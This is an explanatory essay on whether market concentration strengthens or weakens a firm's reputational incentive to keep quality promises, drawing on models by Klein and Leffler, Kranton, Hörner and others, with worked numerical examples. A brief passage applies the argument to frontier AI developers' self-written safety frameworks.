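# Does market concentration strengthen or weaken a firm's reason to protect its reputation?

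## How a reputation gives a firm a reason to keep its promises

A firm's reputation is what buyers believe about its skill and conduct, based on their own purchases, other people's reports and anything else they know about it. It matters most when buyers pay before they can find out what they have bought. Courts are often little help in such cases, because a lawsuit costs too much or because nobody could prove, for example, that a meal was worse than promised. But buyers can still refuse to come back. If a firm would lose more from their refusal than it could gain by breaking a promise, it has a reason to keep the promise, called a reputational incentive.

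Economists have built models in which market concentration strengthens a firm's reason to protect its reputation, and others in which it weakens it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a firm will keep a promise about quality only if it earns a continuing profit that it would lose by cheating. Competition tends to reduce that profit, and Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, found that competition for market share can eliminate it. These results suggest that concentration strengthens the incentive. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, argued instead that competition keeps a firm honest because disappointed customers can switch to another firm. Another argument in favor of concentration is that a dominant firm has the most valuable name to lose. These arguments reach different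 conclusions but can all be sound, because they concern different parts of a firm's calculation about whether to keep its promises.

### What the buyer cannot see

*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) describes a chef who owns a restaurant and can buy either fresh, expensive ingredients or cheap ones. The diner pays for fresh ingredients but cannot see which kind the chef used. Economists use the term moral hazard for the chef's temptation to do less than promised when the buyer cannot see the work. A chef who lacks talent is a separate problem, because the threat of losing customers will not improve the cooking.

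How quickly buyers can judge quality depends on the product. They cannot be sure of a bottle of wine before opening it, but they can judge it after the first glass. Wine is therefore an experience good, one whose quality the buyer learns only by using it. A car repair is harder to judge. The car runs again, but its owner may not know whether it needed the new part, or whether the garage fitted one at all. This makes the repair a credence good, one whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use "credence good" for two different situations. Sometimes buyers do not know what they need but can tell whether the problem has gone away. In other cases they know what they want, such as organic food, but never learn whether they got it.

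Reputation gives a firm less reason to do good work when customers cannot recognise bad work, because they cannot punish what they do not notice. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the familiar advice that car owners should have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk. It also cites a Swiss study which found that the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than the chance for doctors and their families. Doctors may differ from other patients in their health or their willingness to have surgery, so the gap does not prove cheating, but it is what one would expect if sellers take more care with buyers who can check their work.

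### The trade-off in one line

Suppose a firm has promised high quality and could quietly deliver low quality instead. Write G for the gain from cheating, meaning what the firm saves or earns at once by breaking its promise. Write V_G for its future profit with a good reputation and V_B for its future profit with a bad one. The difference, V_G − V_B, is the reputation at stake. The firm loses it only if somebody discovers the cheating, which happens with probability d. The loss also comes later, so the firm scales it down by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a dollar next year is worth to it today. The firm keeps its promise if

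G ≤ d × δ × (V_G − V_B).

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, states the same condition in words for the case where everyone learns the truth at the end of each period (d = 1). Klein and Leffler deliberately left courts and conscience out of the condition, assuming that no third party enforces contracts and that managers do not value honesty for its own sake. Real firms face lawsuits and employ some honest people, so a firm that does not meet the condition may still keep its promises for reasons other than its reputation.

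Suppose a company sells 1,000 tins of paint a year at $50 each and promises that the paint will last. Durable paint costs $40 a tin to make and poor paint costs $30, and buyers cannot tell them apart in the shop. Cheating for one year saves $10 a tin, so G is $10,000. Honest trade also earns $10 a tin, or $10,000 a year. If δ is 0.9, earning that every year forever is worth $10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), so V_G is $100,000. If buyers found out about the cheating, the company could sell its paint only as poor paint, at $32 a tin. It would then earn $2,000 a year, which makes V_B $20,000. If the chance of discovery is one half, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.9 × ($100,000 − $20,000), or $36,000. This is well above G, so the company makes durable paint. It would stop doing so if the chance of discovery fell below about 14 percent.

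Good products sometimes fail too, which affects how discovery enters the condition. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, models a shoddy product that always breaks down and a well-made one that breaks down with probability α. Buyers see only whether the product breaks down. Cheating therefore raises the firm's risk of losing their trust from α to 1, so d in the condition should be the increase, 1 − α. If the paint from one good tin in ten peels anyway, d can be at most 0.9.

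This noise also hurts honest firms, which sometimes lose customers through bad luck. If buyers left forever after every breakdown, no seller would last. In Cabral's model, buyers stay away for T periods and then return, so V_B = δ^T × V_G. With δ at 0.9, a one-year boycott leaves the firm with 90 percent of the value of a good reputation, and a seven-year boycott leaves it with a little under half. The best boycott in the model is the shortest one that still deters cheating.

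Cabral also distinguishes two meanings of "reputation" that people conflate. In one, buyers expect a firm to act in a certain way and stop buying when it doesn't, as in the models of Klein and Leffler and of Kranton. In the other, buyers believe a firm is competent or honest by nature and revise that belief as they gain experience. Hörner's model has both elements. The condition covers either case, since V_G and V_B are just what the firm earns when buyers think well or badly of it, but the size of the gap between them can depend heavily on how readily buyers change their minds.

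Bar-Isaac and Tadelis name four factors that determine how well reputation works: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn, how much the seller values future dealings, and how strongly demand responds to reputation. The last three correspond roughly to d, δ and V_G − V_B. The number of firms in the market can matter only by changing these four factors.

### What concentration measures

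Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. One early measure, which OpenStax's *Corporate Mergers* describes, adds up the shares of the largest firms, typically the top four to eight. American competition authorities now generally use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of sales:

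30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600.

A single firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum. The authorities treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so a market of equal firms is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so four firms with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent would score 5,200, twice the figure in the Department's example, even though the top four firms hold the whole market in both cases.

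A market's concentration is different from the size of any one firm in it. If one firm has 30 percent of sales and seventy others have 1 percent each, the market's HHI is 970, below even the moderate range. Yet the leader's share is as large as that of either leader in the example that scored 2,600. American merger policy treats the two separately. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a merged firm's share above 30 percent can count against a merger even where the market's HHI is low, provided the merger raises the index by more than 100 points. A firm's size in dollars is a third measure. If a village has only one bakery, the market's HHI is 10,000, but the bakery has very little money at stake.

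The index also doesn't measure how willing buyers are to replace one product with another. A market split equally between two firms scores 5,000 whether their goods are nearly identical or barely comparable. Bar-Isaac's model therefore has separate parameters for the number of rivals and for substitutability, which runs from 0 to 1. When substitutability is 0, the firm is in effect a monopolist, because rivals have no effect on its price however many there are.

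### How concentration moves the terms

The table below shows how changes in the paint company's market can affect the two values of its reputation. In every case, the company sells 1,000 tins and can save $10,000 by cheating, d is 0.5, and δ is 0.9. Only the prices and the resulting values of reputation differ.

| Market | Honest price | V_G | V_B | d × δ × (V_G − V_B) | Keeps its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
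| Several rivals | $50 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $36,000 | Yes |
| Many rivals | $42 | $20,000 | $0 | $9,000 | No |
| No rivals, and buyers must have paint | $60 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $9,000 | No |
| No rivals, but buyers can use wallpaper | $60 | $200,000 | $0 | $90,000 | Yes |

With many rivals, the honest margin falls to $2 a tin, so the company has little future profit to lose. This is the worry behind the quality premium, the margin of price over the cost of high quality that makes future sales worth protecting. In the third row the margin is $20, but a sole seller of something people need can still charge $48 for paint that everybody knows is bad. Its good name is worth $200,000 and its bad name $180,000. The company therefore has only $20,000 at stake, the same as in the crowded market, but here the stake is small because a bad name is worth almost as much as a good one.

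The last row has the same HHI as the third but ten times the incentive, because disappointed buyers can switch to wallpaper. A monopolist can face an exit threat, the prospect that unhappy customers will leave, if a product outside its market is an acceptable substitute. Different numbers could make firms in the crowded market honest too. The table shows that the HHI alone doesn't determine a firm's incentive to keep its promises, but it doesn't show which case is common.

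The gain from cheating, G, can also vary. Bar-Isaac notes that a firm with a smaller market share saves on fewer units when it cheats, which lowers G, though its future profit is likely to shrink too. The effect of price on G depends on the model. In Kranton's model, the saving per unit is the difference in cost between good and bad quality, whatever the price. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm can expand its output while the deception lasts, so a higher price raises the rewards for both honesty and cheating.

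Concentration can make cheating easier or harder to detect. Klein and Leffler observe that a large firm's customers are more likely to have friends and relatives who also bought from it, so bad news reaches the next buyer sooner and cheating is profitable for less time. If this raised d from 0.5 to 0.6 for the paint monopolist in the third row, the right-hand side would become $10,800 and the company would keep its promise after all. But buyers who can compare several sellers may find it easier to tell poor work from bad luck. Both effects assume that buyers know which firm made each product. When they don't, Klein and Leffler point out, one firm's bad product reduces the whole industry's sales, and that firm bears only part of the loss.

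Most models hold δ constant, but a firm that expects rivals to drive it out of business in two years has less future business to protect than one that feels secure. Concentration can therefore affect every term in the condition, often pushing two of them in opposite directions. Whether it strengthens or weakens a firm's reason to protect its reputation depends on how much each term changes, which in turn depends on what buyers can see, what alternatives they have and how firms set their prices.

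These details matter for frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and how it will respond if it finds them. The company writes the policy itself and can usually amend it, customers' contracts seldom cover it, and laws that require a developer to follow its own framework are few and recent. Enforcement, where there is any, comes mostly from the risk to the company's reputation. The promise also resembles a credence good, because a customer can use a model every day without learning whether the company ran the tests it described.

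## Quality premiums and how competition can erode them

The paint company kept its promise at $50 a tin but not at $42. Klein and Leffler worked out how high a price must be to keep a firm honest, and argued that buyers will keep paying that price even when many firms compete. Other economists doubt this, because rivals may be able to undercut it.

### Why a firm cheats when price equals cost

Klein and Leffler designed their model to make cheating as easy to punish as possible. If a firm shortchanges one customer, every customer knows by the next period and nobody forgets, and the firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Buyers' only disadvantage is that, before buying, they can check only whether a product meets some minimum standard.

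Suppose an umbrella costs $10 to make well and $6 to make badly, including the ordinary return that the owner's money and time could earn elsewhere. Customers buy one a year, and δ is 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Competition normally pushes price down to cost, here $10, so an honest firm makes no profit in any year. A firm that sells flimsy umbrellas at $10 makes $4 on each and then loses all its customers, but honest sales to them would have earned no profit anyway, so the firm will always cheat. Buyers can work this out, so they will not pay more than $6 for any umbrella, and nobody makes good ones.

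A high enough price makes honesty more profitable than cheating. At $11, an honest firm earns $1 a year per customer, which is worth $10 if it goes on forever, while a cheat gets $5 once. At $10.20, honesty is worth $2 and cheating $4.20. The two are equal at about $10.44, the lowest price at which the firm has no reason to cheat. The 44 cents above the honest firm's cost is the quality premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

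This calculation assumes that a cheat sells no more umbrellas than an honest firm. Klein and Leffler also allow for a cheat that expands its output, which requires a larger premium. At an interest rate of 5 percent, some premium will still work unless the cheat's extra output can exceed 20 times what it would sell honestly. They give money as an example of a product for which no premium could keep a private issuer honest, because printing more costs almost nothing, so governments usually supply it instead.

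Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same premium and showed that it grows with the time buyers take to learn a product's quality. By his formula, the umbrella premium would rise from 44 cents to $2.77 if buyers needed five years instead of one to learn what they had bought. The premium shrinks if buyers can rule out the worst goods. If the cheapest umbrella that passes inspection costs $8 to make instead of $6, a cheat saves only $2 and the premium falls to 22 cents. A legal minimum standard also lowers the premium, though it hurts buyers who would have preferred something cheaper and worse.

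A quality premium can't deter cheating if everyone knows when the firm will close. In its final year the firm has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat, and buyers will pay only $6. It then has nothing to protect in the year before, so it will cheat that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler answer that buyers seldom know the closing date. If nobody knows it, the firm may still have enough future sales at stake to deter it from cheating.

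### How the premium can survive free entry

Klein and Leffler argue that even if a steady profit of 44 cents an umbrella attracts new firms, they need not push the price back down, because buyers know a lower price would not keep a seller honest. Buyers therefore refuse to buy good umbrellas for less than $10.44, which in effect enforces a minimum price.

Klein and Leffler argue that firms then compete by spending on assets that become worthless if the firm loses its customers, such as a logo, an expensive sign with the firm's name on it, or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Firms keep spending until they have used up the whole value of the premium. In the umbrella example, that is $4 per customer, because 44 cents a year starting next year is worth $4 today. A firm with 1,000 customers would spend $4,000 before it opened and then earn $444 a year, which is only a normal return on the money.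 That return gives other firms no reason to enter the industry, but a firm already in it would still lose its premium if its customers left.

The spending works like a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats. This is why the assets must have no resale value. If the firm could sell its fittings for the $4,000 it paid, it could cheat, close the shop and get its money back. But Klein and Leffler add that money already spent does not affect what a firm will do next. The firm stays honest because it would lose the premium by cheating. The spending matters to buyers who don't know the firm's costs, since it is evidence that the firm expects to sell at a premium for years. Klein and Leffler use this to explain why companies publicise the large fees they pay celebrities, which would be odd if they wanted the endorsements to look spontaneous.

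They also report that unbranded products had 7 percent of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1 percent for children's aspirin. We would expect this difference if parents pay more for assurance when a bad product would do more harm, but a wish not to feel stingy would produce the same figures.

Production equipment, like a sign, can give a firm something to lose. In one of Klein and Leffler's examples, a franchisee puts up fixtures on land that the franchise company controls, and loses most of their cost if the company ends the arrangement. Even under strong competition, long-run prices have to cover such investments, or nobody would make them. A firm with a lot of specialised equipment may therefore have enough to lose without any further premium.

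Rasmusen (1989), in *A Simple Model of Product Quality with Elastic Demand*, showed that the spending must come at the start. If the sign cost 44 cents per customer every year, an honest firm would again earn nothing, and it would do better to cheat and close. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, raised a more basic problem. Klein and Leffler's model does not explain why any firm would spend the money. Buyers who know what umbrellas cost to make can already see that $10.44 is enough, so they learn nothing from a fancy sign. The firms that buyers happen to trust could keep the profit, while newcomers sold nothing. Spending makes sense once buyers are unsure of each firm's costs. A firm that can make good umbrellas cheaply can then set itself apart by spending at least as much at the start as a cheat could recover in one round of sales.

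In Shapiro's model, entry uses up the profit in a different way. Buyers assume that a newcomer makes flimsy umbrellas until it has shown otherwise, so it has to sell good ones at $6 in its first year. It loses $4 on each customer that year and earns 44 cents a year afterwards. Those later earnings are worth exactly $4, so the premium is the return on the early losses.

Neither account requires a concentrated market. The price stays up because buyers distrust any firm that charges less, and they can do that however many firms there are.

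### Why a rival might undercut it

The premium depends on this distrust of low prices, which competition can weaken. Stiglitz (1987), in *The Causes and Consequences of The Dependence of Quality on Price*, described buyers who conclude that anything below the price that keeps firms honest must be low quality. But in *Imperfect information in the product market* (1989) he asked how the premium could last. As Hörner puts it, a reputation is valuable only if it brings profit, and competition is supposed to drive profit to zero. Fedele and Tedeschi (2014), in *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, explain how a new firm can undercut the premium. It offers a low price for a short time and plans to charge the full premium later. Buyers have good reason to trust it, because it will want to keep that later premium.

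Kranton turned this into a proof. In her model each buyer wants one unit per period and can see every firm's price. At the end of the period all buyers learn what quality each firm supplied, and they never again pay for high quality from a firm that cheated. A firm chooses its quality after it knows how many customers it has, so it is most tempted to cheat when it has unusually many. The lowest price that keeps it honest even then is

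p* = c_H + ((1 − δ)/δ) × D × (c_H − c_L),

where c_H and c_L are the costs of high and low quality and D is the firm's highest possible market share divided by its expected share. If its share never varies, D is 1. With the umbrella figures,

p* = 10 + (0.1/0.9) × 1 × 4 ≈ 10.44,

the same price as before. If the firm sometimes has twice its usual number of customers, D is 2 and the price rises to $10.89. In one of Kranton's examples a firm could, by luck, serve the entire market in a single period, which makes D equal to one divided by its expected share. Two equal firms would then need $10.89 and ten equal firms $14.44. In that example, a less concentrated market needs a larger premium to keep firms honest.

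Now suppose every firm charges $10.44, D is 1, and a firm with 100 customers cuts its price to $10.20 for one year. Cheating would still save the firm $4 on each umbrella. Staying honest would still keep each customer's future purchases, which are worth $4 as long as the price goes back up next year. The firm collects $10.20 this year whether it cheats or not, so it still has just enough reason to be honest. Buyers can see this, so they trust that the umbrella is good, and some of them switch.

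If 20 new customers come and stay, the firm sells 120 umbrellas at a margin of 20 cents and earns $24 this year instead of $44.44. From next year it earns an extra $8.89 a year, worth $80 today. It therefore gives up about $20 to gain $80. Six new customers would be enough to make the cut worthwhile.

Kranton's general result requires that a price cut raise the firm's present and future market share enough to make up for the lost margin, and that it not increase D. Under these conditions, no steady state exists in which firms always supply high quality without colluding on price. If all firms charged p* or more, some firm would gain by cutting its price. They cannot all charge less, because p* is by definition the lowest price at which firms keep supplying high quality. If buyers come to expect such cuts every year, the future premium that made the first cut believable disappears.

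Kranton therefore disagrees with Klein and Leffler and with Shapiro about what sensible buyers would believe. In their models, buyers turn down the $10.20 umbrella because they fear being cheated, although the firm would have had no reason to cheat them. Kranton points out that Shapiro conceded that consumers' expectations in his model are "not fully rational", because newcomers' goods are better on average than buyers expect. Her argument is the stronger one if buyers understand the firm's position as well as these models assume. Her proof shows that high quality from every firm in every period could not last, but not how far quality would fall.

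### When price cuts stop paying

The result depends on new customers staying. Suppose the 20 who came for the low price will leave as soon as it ends. The firm then has 120 customers this year and 100 afterwards, so D is 1.2. Cheating would save it $480 on this year's umbrellas and lose it future business worth only $400. Buyers would therefore expect it to cheat and would ignore the offer. Even if they believed the offer, the firm would lose about $20 and gain no lasting customers. Kranton adds that a price cut is also unprofitable if serving the extra customers requires new capacity that costs more than they bring in.

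Price cuts can also fail because rivals punish them. Kranton's proof excludes what she calls collusive strategies, in which firms base their prices on what others charged in the past. If one umbrella maker cuts its price and the others respond by cutting theirs for several years, the first firm gains few customers and loses its premium. A shared understanding that nobody undercuts can keep the price above p*, and therefore quality high, even if the firms care only about profits.

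Concentration matters most here because it weakens the temptation to undercut rivals. A firm with half the market can at most double its sales by undercutting, while a firm with a tenth of it might increase them tenfold. Market power can also come from differences between products. In *Competition and Reputation*, Marimon, Nicolini and Teles (1999) studied firms whose products are imperfect substitutes and found that, with enough market power, reputation can sustain the outcome that would occur if buyers could see quality in advance.

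### Guilds and professional associations

Kranton suggests that guilds did openly what firms can do through tacit agreement. Medieval craft guilds policed quality in some detail. German butchers' guilds forbade members to put worm-eaten meat in sausages, add flour to lard, or pump water into an animal's lungs and belly to make it heavier. In fourteenth-century Fez, guilds displayed defective goods on a pillory with the maker's name, so buyers throughout the city knew whom to avoid. Klein and Leffler's mechanism depends on buyers having this information.

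But guilds also restricted competition. They required apprenticeships, limited how many apprentices and servants a shop could have, made members take long holidays, and banned work after nightfall. On Kranton's argument, these rules helped maintain quality, because exposing cheats achieves little if honest work earns no premium. She notes that where different guilds fought over the right to make the same product, both the guilds and the public complained of shoddy goods and fraud. This suggests that competition lowered quality, but guilds had an interest in blaming bad work on their rivals, and we cannot use this history to separate the effect of limiting competition from the effect of inspections.

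Her American examples have similar problems. Until the 1870s anyone in the United States could practise medicine. The American Medical Association then gained control over licensing and medical schools, the number of physicians fell sharply, and their average real income more than doubled in the early twentieth century. Medical care also improved, but some of that improvement must have come from keeping out people with no training, regardless of any effect on the incentives of those who remained. Kranton also describes a union of hotel and restaurant workers that held trials for members whom employers accused of poor work. Many employers agreed to hire only through the union or to give its members preference. She takes this as a sign that the members gave good service, but the union's bargaining power could also explain why employers agreed.

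American courts have been unwilling to accept this kind of argument. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, and when the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it and refused to consider a defense based on safety or quality. Kranton's model gives the engineers' argument a logical basis but does not prove that their ban made any building safer. She accepts that some buyers will go without if firms are allowed to keep prices up, and describes a trade-off between that loss and the gain in quality.

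### A model in which price cuts backfire

In Fedele and Tedeschi's model, firms sustain high quality without a guild or any collusion, even though anyone may enter the market and firms compete on price. Hörner's answer to Stiglitz relies on some firms being bad by nature, but here all firms have the same abilities and differ only in what they choose to do out of the buyer's sight, which economists call hidden action. Buyers use the price and the promised quality to work out whether a firm would gain by breaking its promise. Firms charge just enough to make honesty worthwhile. If a firm offers the same quality at a lower price, buyers conclude that it will cheat, and it loses customers.

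Kranton's buyers draw the opposite conclusion from the same price cut because they expect it to be temporary. Fedele and Tedeschi consider only offers that stay the same from one period to the next, so their buyers judge a low price as if it were permanent. A permanent price of $10.20 would give the umbrella maker a future margin of 20 cents a year per customer, worth $1.80 today. That is less than the $4 it could save by cheating, so buyers are right to stay away. If the price returns to $10.44 after a year, the future margin is worth $4, which matches the saving from cheating, so buyers can trust the firm despite the price cut.

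The different conclusions therefore come from the assumption that offers stay the same, which excludes the temporary price cut that Stiglitz's objection depends on. The assumption may suit a market where firms find it hard to raise prices after lowering them, but it is less convincing where introductory offers are common and everybody knows the price will go up.

Their model also needs something to limit entry. They assume that news of cheating spreads faster when the firm is large. As more firms share the market, each becomes smaller and harder to catch, and the quality it can credibly promise falls. A social convention limits this decline, because buyers will not consider an offer below a certain quality. In one of their numerical examples, six firms can enter, because a seventh would push quality below the accepted level. The convention lasts because each buyer expects others to avoid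 a substandard firm, and a firm with almost no customers could cheat the few it had with little risk. Other beliefs would lead to other outcomes. In an earlier version, *Reputation and competition with social convention*, they found that without the convention more firms enter, quality is worse and consumers lose.

Fedele and Tedeschi then tried the opposite assumption, that small firms are easier to catch cheating. Under this assumption, quality rises as firms enter, and the market can support a very large number of them. Each firm still earns a premium on every sale. In their model, concentration raises quality only if buyers find out about a large firm's cheating more readily than a small one's.

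## How customers' ability to leave disciplines a firm

In Klein and Leffler's model and in Kranton's, buyers find out for certain whether a firm has cheated. A restaurant's customers rarely know for certain, because a careful kitchen sometimes serves a bad meal and a careless one sometimes serves a good one. They have to judge the kitchen over several meals. This uncertainty makes it harder to keep a firm honest, but it also lets competition help, because a disappointed customer may have somewhere better to go.

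### Why a trusted monopolist starts to slack

The difficulty first appeared in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999), which models a manager whose pay each year equals what employers expect the manager to produce. Employers see only output, which depends on talent, effort and luck. A young manager works hard because a good year raises employers' estimate of the manager's talent, and so raises later pay. But employers learn less from each new year than from the one before. If they start out as unsure about the manager's talent as they are about one year's luck, they give the first year's output a weight of one half when they update their estimate of talent, and the tenth year's output a weight of one eleventh. The manager's effort shrinks towards zero as that weight does.

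Employers know how hard a manager with a given length of record will work, and they allow for it when judging talent. A young manager still has to work hard, because a manager who did less than employers expect would look untalented.

Hörner applied the argument to a firm with no rivals. Suppose a town has one restaurant, whose cook is either good or bad. A good cook can take care, at an extra cost of c per customer, or cut corners. A bad cook always cuts corners. Care produces a good meal with probability α, and cutting corners produces one with a lower probability β. A good meal is worth 1 to the customer and a bad meal 0, in the same units as prices and costs. Hörner illustrated the model with α = 0.7, β = 0.35 and c = 0.1. The probability that customers assign to the cook being good is φ.

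If customers expect a good cook always to take care, they will pay up to β + (α − β)φ for a meal. When they think the cook is as likely to be good as bad, the restaurant can charge 0.12 more tomorrow after a good meal than after a bad one. When they are 99 percent sure that the cook is good, they attribute a bad meal to luck, so the difference is less than 0.006, and a few more good meals will eliminate even that. Care costs 0.1 today, so a cook this trusted will not take care. Customers can foresee this, so they cannot keep expecting a good cook always to take care, and there is no equilibrium in which the monopolist always does.

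Even under this argument, a monopolist has good reason to work hard while customers are still making up their minds. The argument also depends on their doubts fading. Holmstrom found that effort lasts if talent drifts over time, because old results go out of date, although a manager who cares less about the future than the present still works less than would be efficient. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market in which firms occasionally leave and newcomers compete to inherit their reputations. If customers cannot see the change of ownership, they can never be completely sure who runs the firm, so a good owner still has a reason to work hard to prove its quality.

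Customers could also stay away for a while after every bad meal, as they do in Cabral's model. But if the town had only one restaurant, they would also punish themselves by refusing a cook they still think well of. Hörner points out that nobody has to make this sacrifice when there are other restaurants to go to.

### Why being better than rivals matters

Now suppose the town has many restaurants and customers can switch freely between them. Customers know how meals at their own restaurant have turned out since they started going there, but not how meals have turned out elsewhere. If they decide to leave, they see what the other restaurants charge and whether those restaurants have regular customers. To keep things simple, everyone who eats at a restaurant on the same day gets the same result.

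If 5 percent of new restaurants have good cooks, Hörner's numbers imply that after ten good meals in a row, a restaurant's customers are about 98 percent sure that its cook is good. One bad meal lowers this to 96 percent, a drop that a monopolist could tolerate. But confidence in restaurants of the same age that served another good meal has risen to 99 percent. If those restaurants charge the same price, the first restaurant's customers do better by switching, so they all leave.

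Hörner proved that customers must leave a firm after a single bad outcome if good firms always work hard and firms of the same age all charge the same price. Customers who can move freely must all expect to do equally well, or those who expected less would move. Some customers must stay with the firms that have perfect records, because those firms would otherwise have no reason to work hard. A customer whose firm has a worse record expects less for the same price, and is therefore better off moving to a firm with a perfect record.

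Competition solves the monopolist's problem by changing what customers compare the firm with. Their opinion of a cook eventually settles, but the surviving rivals' reputations rise along with the cook's, so a single failure always puts the restaurant behind its rivals. A fixed alternative such as eating at home would not have this effect, because it does not become more attractive as the restaurant's reputation improves. In the earlier paint example, buyers' option to switch to wallpaper was enough to discipline a monopolist only because those who discovered the cheating could not mistake it for bad luck.

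A restaurant with a short record might try to pass for an older one by raising its price. Its regulars know how new it is and would leave, and other customers would see the empty tables and stay away. Hörner notes that many suppliers try hard to look popular, which makes sense if customers judge a firm by how many others buy from it.

Cutting the price does not work either, because customers in Hörner's model, like those in Klein and Leffler's, distrust an unexpectedly low price. But Hörner concedes that sophisticated buyers might, like those in Kranton's model, take a low price as a sign that the firm expects higher prices or more customers later, so his model is open to her objection too.

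### What a record of success is worth

In the full version of the model, new restaurants open in every period and those that fail close. A firm with i successes and no failures charges

p_i = (α − β)(φ_i − φ_0) − βc/(α − β).

Here φ_0 is the share of good firms among newcomers, and φ_i is the probability that a firm with i straight successes is good. The first term is how much more a customer expects to get from this firm than from a newcomer. The second, βc/(α − β), is the amount by which a newcomer's price falls below zero. Together, these terms make customers equally happy with a cheap newcomer and an expensive firm with a long record.

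With α = 0.7 and β = 0.35, a good firm that takes care is twice as likely to succeed as a bad one, so each success doubles the odds that the firm is good. The odds start at 1 to 19 and reach 32 to 19 after five successes. The table shows the resulting prices and how much the firm's latest success changes its number of customers.

| Successes in a row | Probability that the firm is good | Price | Customers, compared with the period before |
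|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −0.10 | – |
| 1 | 10% | −0.08 | × 18 |
| 2 | 17% | −0.06 | × 6.7 |
| 3 | 30% | −0.01 | × 3.3 |
| 4 | 46% | 0.04 | × 2.0 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.10 | × 1.4 |
| 7 | 87% | 0.19 | × 1.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.23 | × 0.9 |

The model sets the cost of careless work at zero, so a price of −0.10 is 0.10 below the cost of making a careless meal. Newcomers must lose money at first, as in Shapiro's model, because otherwise anyone could open a restaurant, cook carelessly for one period and leave with a profit. After the fifth success, the price only just covers the cost of care. It then levels off at about 0.23, well above that cost, so old firms earn a quality premium.

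Success brings young firms mainly new customers and old firms mainly higher prices. Counting both, a success at any age is worth about 0.29 in the next period for each customer the firm serves today. A failure leaves the firm with nothing. Taking care raises the chance of success by 0.35, and δ is 0.99, so the benefit of care is 0.35 × 0.99 × 0.29, or about 0.10. This equals the cost of care because Hörner assumes that competition pushes prices down until good firms have only just enough reason to work hard.

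For such an equilibrium to exist, care must not cost too much:

c < δ(α − β)²(1 − φ_0)/α.

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.99 × 0.35² × 0.95 / 0.7, or about 0.165, so a cost of 0.1 is low enough. Customers must also prefer a newcomer to staying at home, which they do if staying at home is worth less than about 0.47.

The limit exists because the number of customers is finite. If care costs more, newcomers have to start with a bigger discount, and older firms must lower their prices to compete. The reward for success then has to come from gaining customers instead of from higher prices. When the cost of care, c, is above 0.165, an old firm would have to increase its number of customers by more than 43 percent with every success. Failures remove only 30 percent of good firms each period, so the survivors would eventually need more customers than there are.

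The limit also depends on what share of newcomers are good. If half were good instead of 5 percent, the limit would fall to about 0.087, and firms would no longer have enough reason to take care at a cost of 0.1. Customers would give up little by trying a newcomer, so an established firm could not charge much more for its record. The threat of exit therefore works only if there are rivals worth leaving for, but it weakens if untested firms are almost as attractive as proven ones. It also weakens when results reveal less about effort. If careless cooks served a good meal half the time, the limit would be only 0.054.

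### When leaving loses its force

In the model, bad luck drives most good firms out of business. Of 1,000 new restaurants, 50 have good cooks. After five rounds, about 8 of those are still open, along with 5 with bad cooks, and the other 42 good ones have closed. Good firms keep failing at the same rate even in an old generation that has hardly any bad firms left.

Hörner showed that the threat of customers leaving does not need to be this severe. Suppose diners at the same restaurant on the same night can have different experiences, and that a careful restaurant disappoints 30 of every 100 diners while a careless one disappoints 65. The disappointed diners leave and the others stay, so no restaurant loses all its customers at once. Good firms still have reason to work hard under nearly the same conditions as before, and they gain market share from bad ones.

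Switching costs are a more serious problem. A customer who leaves the restaurant with ten good meals and one bad one can expect to gain only about 0.01 on the next meal, so even a slight inconvenience could outweigh the gain. The gain shrinks further as reputations improve, so however small the switching cost, customers of the best firms eventually stop leaving after a failure. Hörner adds that firms with past failures then stay in business, which lowers the average quality of the alternatives and makes leaving even less attractive. The argument also fails if customers have only a rough idea of how good the remaining rivals are. Whether it applies to frontier AI developers therefore depends partly on how easily their customers can change supplier.

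Customers may also forgive a failure if the firm lowers its price. Hörner notes that lawyers, doctors and professional athletes often earn less after a bad spell without losing all their clients. Forgiveness weakens the incentive to work hard because a firm that fails keeps some of its business and successful firms attract fewer of its customers. With forgiveness, firms will always work hard only if care costs them very little and customers have poor alternatives outside the market.

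Hörner's earlier working paper considers an even milder penalty, in which a firm that fails stays open but charges the same price again and misses one period's growth, much as a restaurant that loses an award might be unable to raise its prices. This can be enough to keep a firm working hard while it is still gaining customers, but its long-run margin over cost must be 1/(1 − α) times as large as when customers leave at once, or about 3.3 times with α at 0.7. If the firm's size is constant, the incentive eventually disappears, because missing one price increase costs the firm almost nothing once its price is near the maximum. Forgiving customers should therefore weaken the incentive more where a dominant firm already serves nearly everyone and has little room to grow.

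Hörner's argument also requires that customers can judge what they get. He concludes that competition alone is unlikely to make a difference when customers have poor information and firms have only limited and costly control over quality. Customers have poor information about many credence goods.

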